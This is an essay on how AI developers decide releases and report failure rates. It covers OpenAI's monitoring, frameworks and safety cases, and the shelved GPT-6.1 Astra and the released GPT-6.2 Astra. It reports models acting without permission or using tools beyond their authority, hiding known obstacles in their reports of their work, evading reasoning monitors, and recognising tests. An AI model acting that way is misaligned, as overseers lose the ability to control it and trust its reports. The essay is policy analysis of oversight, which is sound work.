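In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. According to OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company has extended misalignment monitoring to all use of the model with tools outside the company. Besides providing protection, this monitoring should let OpenAI count flagged failures in use and compare them with its forecasts.

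OpenAI's second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies to smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for most of the risks covered and accepts a remaining risk only with "appropriate safety margins". It sorts models into tiers by what they can do and makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. The rules for accepting risk set no tolerated failure rate and require no confidence interval. Since the policy is OpenAI's public account of how it follows the EU code, the code seems to leave such numbers to the developer.

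The same policy does give an example of a safety margin. OpenAI has treated models as having reached a capability level when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. As with the threshold rule, uncertainty counts against the developer. But someone still has to decide how little doubt must remain before OpenAI can rule the capability out.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also relied on a margin of capability. Barnett and Thiergart note that its first version explicitly assumed a "safety buffer", a gap between the first warning signs of a dangerous ability and the ability itself, and that the version current in 2024 still depended on one implicitly. They consider the assumption poorly supported, because the dangerous ability could appear at the same time as the warning sign. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that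 similar policies at other companies share, including conditions for halting development, efforts to bring out a model's full abilities, and a timetable for evaluations. None of these is a limit on how often a model may fail.

This emphasis on capability makes sense for weapons, because a model that is unable to help build one won't do so even in a billion runs. It is of little use for judging a capable agent that occasionally misuses an ability its customers need. Every database agent can delete tables, for example, so evaluators need to know how often it deletes the wrong one.

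### OpenAI's proposed safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. According to thezvi's summary, the proposed contents include tests of the model's alignment, containment, monitoring, written dissents, an account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

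OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They do not cover internal or public release. They are still relevant to release decisions because OpenAI also suggests numerical limits, or "blocking thresholds", on how often a model recognises that it is being tested. A low overall rate of recognition would not be enough, though, because a model may recognise exactly those tests it would otherwise have failed.

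A safety case could combine evidence that neither release rule handles well alone. The database company could argue that its agent deletes data in fewer than 5 of 10,000 runs, that a backup restores the data in all but 1 of 1,000 cases, and that the agent cannot reach the backup. Readers could then question each claim separately. But, as thezvi notes, listing the known risks may leave out an unknown one.

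### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* also quotes her as saying the bar for public release is extremely high. According to Mint, the model sometimes acted without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks, so OpenAI may have faced a trade-off between persistence and restraint.

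The comparison was with GPT-6 Astra. Jain's published remarks don't include a failure rate, number of runs, confidence interval or release threshold, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the decision was. OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra never tried to exceed its authorised scope in testing (The Next Web, 2026). If OpenAI repeated that test on GPT-6.1 Astra with the same number of runs, the new model would have to fail at least five times before a difference that large had less than a 5% chance of arising between equally safe models. With fewer failures, the new model could have been just as safe as the old one. OpenAI might still have been right to hold it back, because waiting for a later model probably had only modest drawbacks.

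OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its results on most alignment tests were similar to GPT-6 Astra's. But according to the overview of its system card, as quoted by thezvi, the model was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI had found that the model was easier to manipulate into answering dangerous requests, and changed when it refuses. The overview gives no rates or intervals for the alignment comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception", its name for a test of this kind of dishonest reporting.

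OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also less forthcoming about its work than GPT-6 Astra. The two decisions may well be consistent, because GPT-6.1 Astra also had problems with staying within its authority, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agents' work, and OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime. But without the rates and the threshold, a reader cannot tell whether these differences explain the decisions or OpenAI lowered its standard for release.

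Comparing a model with its predecessor cancels out some errors in the test, but small increases in the failure rate can compound over several releases. If each new model fails 20% more often than the last, the failure rate is 2.5 times as high after five releases. When the older model fails once in 10,000 runs, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase needs about 3.4 million runs of each model. A developer that tests less and releases whenever it finds no significant difference could miss every one of these increases.

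Comparing failure rates also doesn't account for growing use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced that input and output prices for GPT-6.2 Astra were 20% lower than for GPT-6 Astra, and that customers could get more done within their usage limits. Both changes encourage wider use, so incidents could increase even if the failure rate fell.

### What should a published rate include?

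A reader needs seven pieces of information to use a published failure rate. The table lists them for the database agent, with invented details where earlier examples included none.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Failures (k) | 1 run with permanent loss of customer data |
| Runs (n) | 10,000, a number fixed before testing began |
| Sampling | One run of each of 10,000 tasks written to resemble ordinary customer work; no attackers |
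| Grader | Comparison with a copy of the database; it caught all 60 deletions planted to check it |
| Safeguards | None active in the test; in use, a person approves bulk deletions |
| Bound | 95% one-sided upper bound of 4.7 in 10,000, or 5.0 allowing for deletions the grader might miss |
| Expected exposure | 1 million runs a day, so 100 deletions a day at the observed rate and about 500 at the upper bound |

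The adjusted bound of 5.0 uses the grader's lowest plausible sensitivity, about 95%, so the two together give at least 90% confidence. The daily figures leave out the effect of human approval, which the company has not measured. Disclosing this lets readers see that the real number could be lower and that testing the approval step would show whether it is.

The number of runs is most important when the count of failures is zero, because readers cannot work out any bound without it. OpenAI showed that fuller reporting is possible when it published the counts, the source of the tasks and the grading method for its simulation of Codex tasks. Readers still don't know the exposure, meaning how many such tasks Codex performs in a day.

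Developers who regard their traffic as a trade secret could still publish it to the nearest power of ten. That figure would be accurate to within a factor of about three, which is much more accurate than a failure rate based on a single failure.
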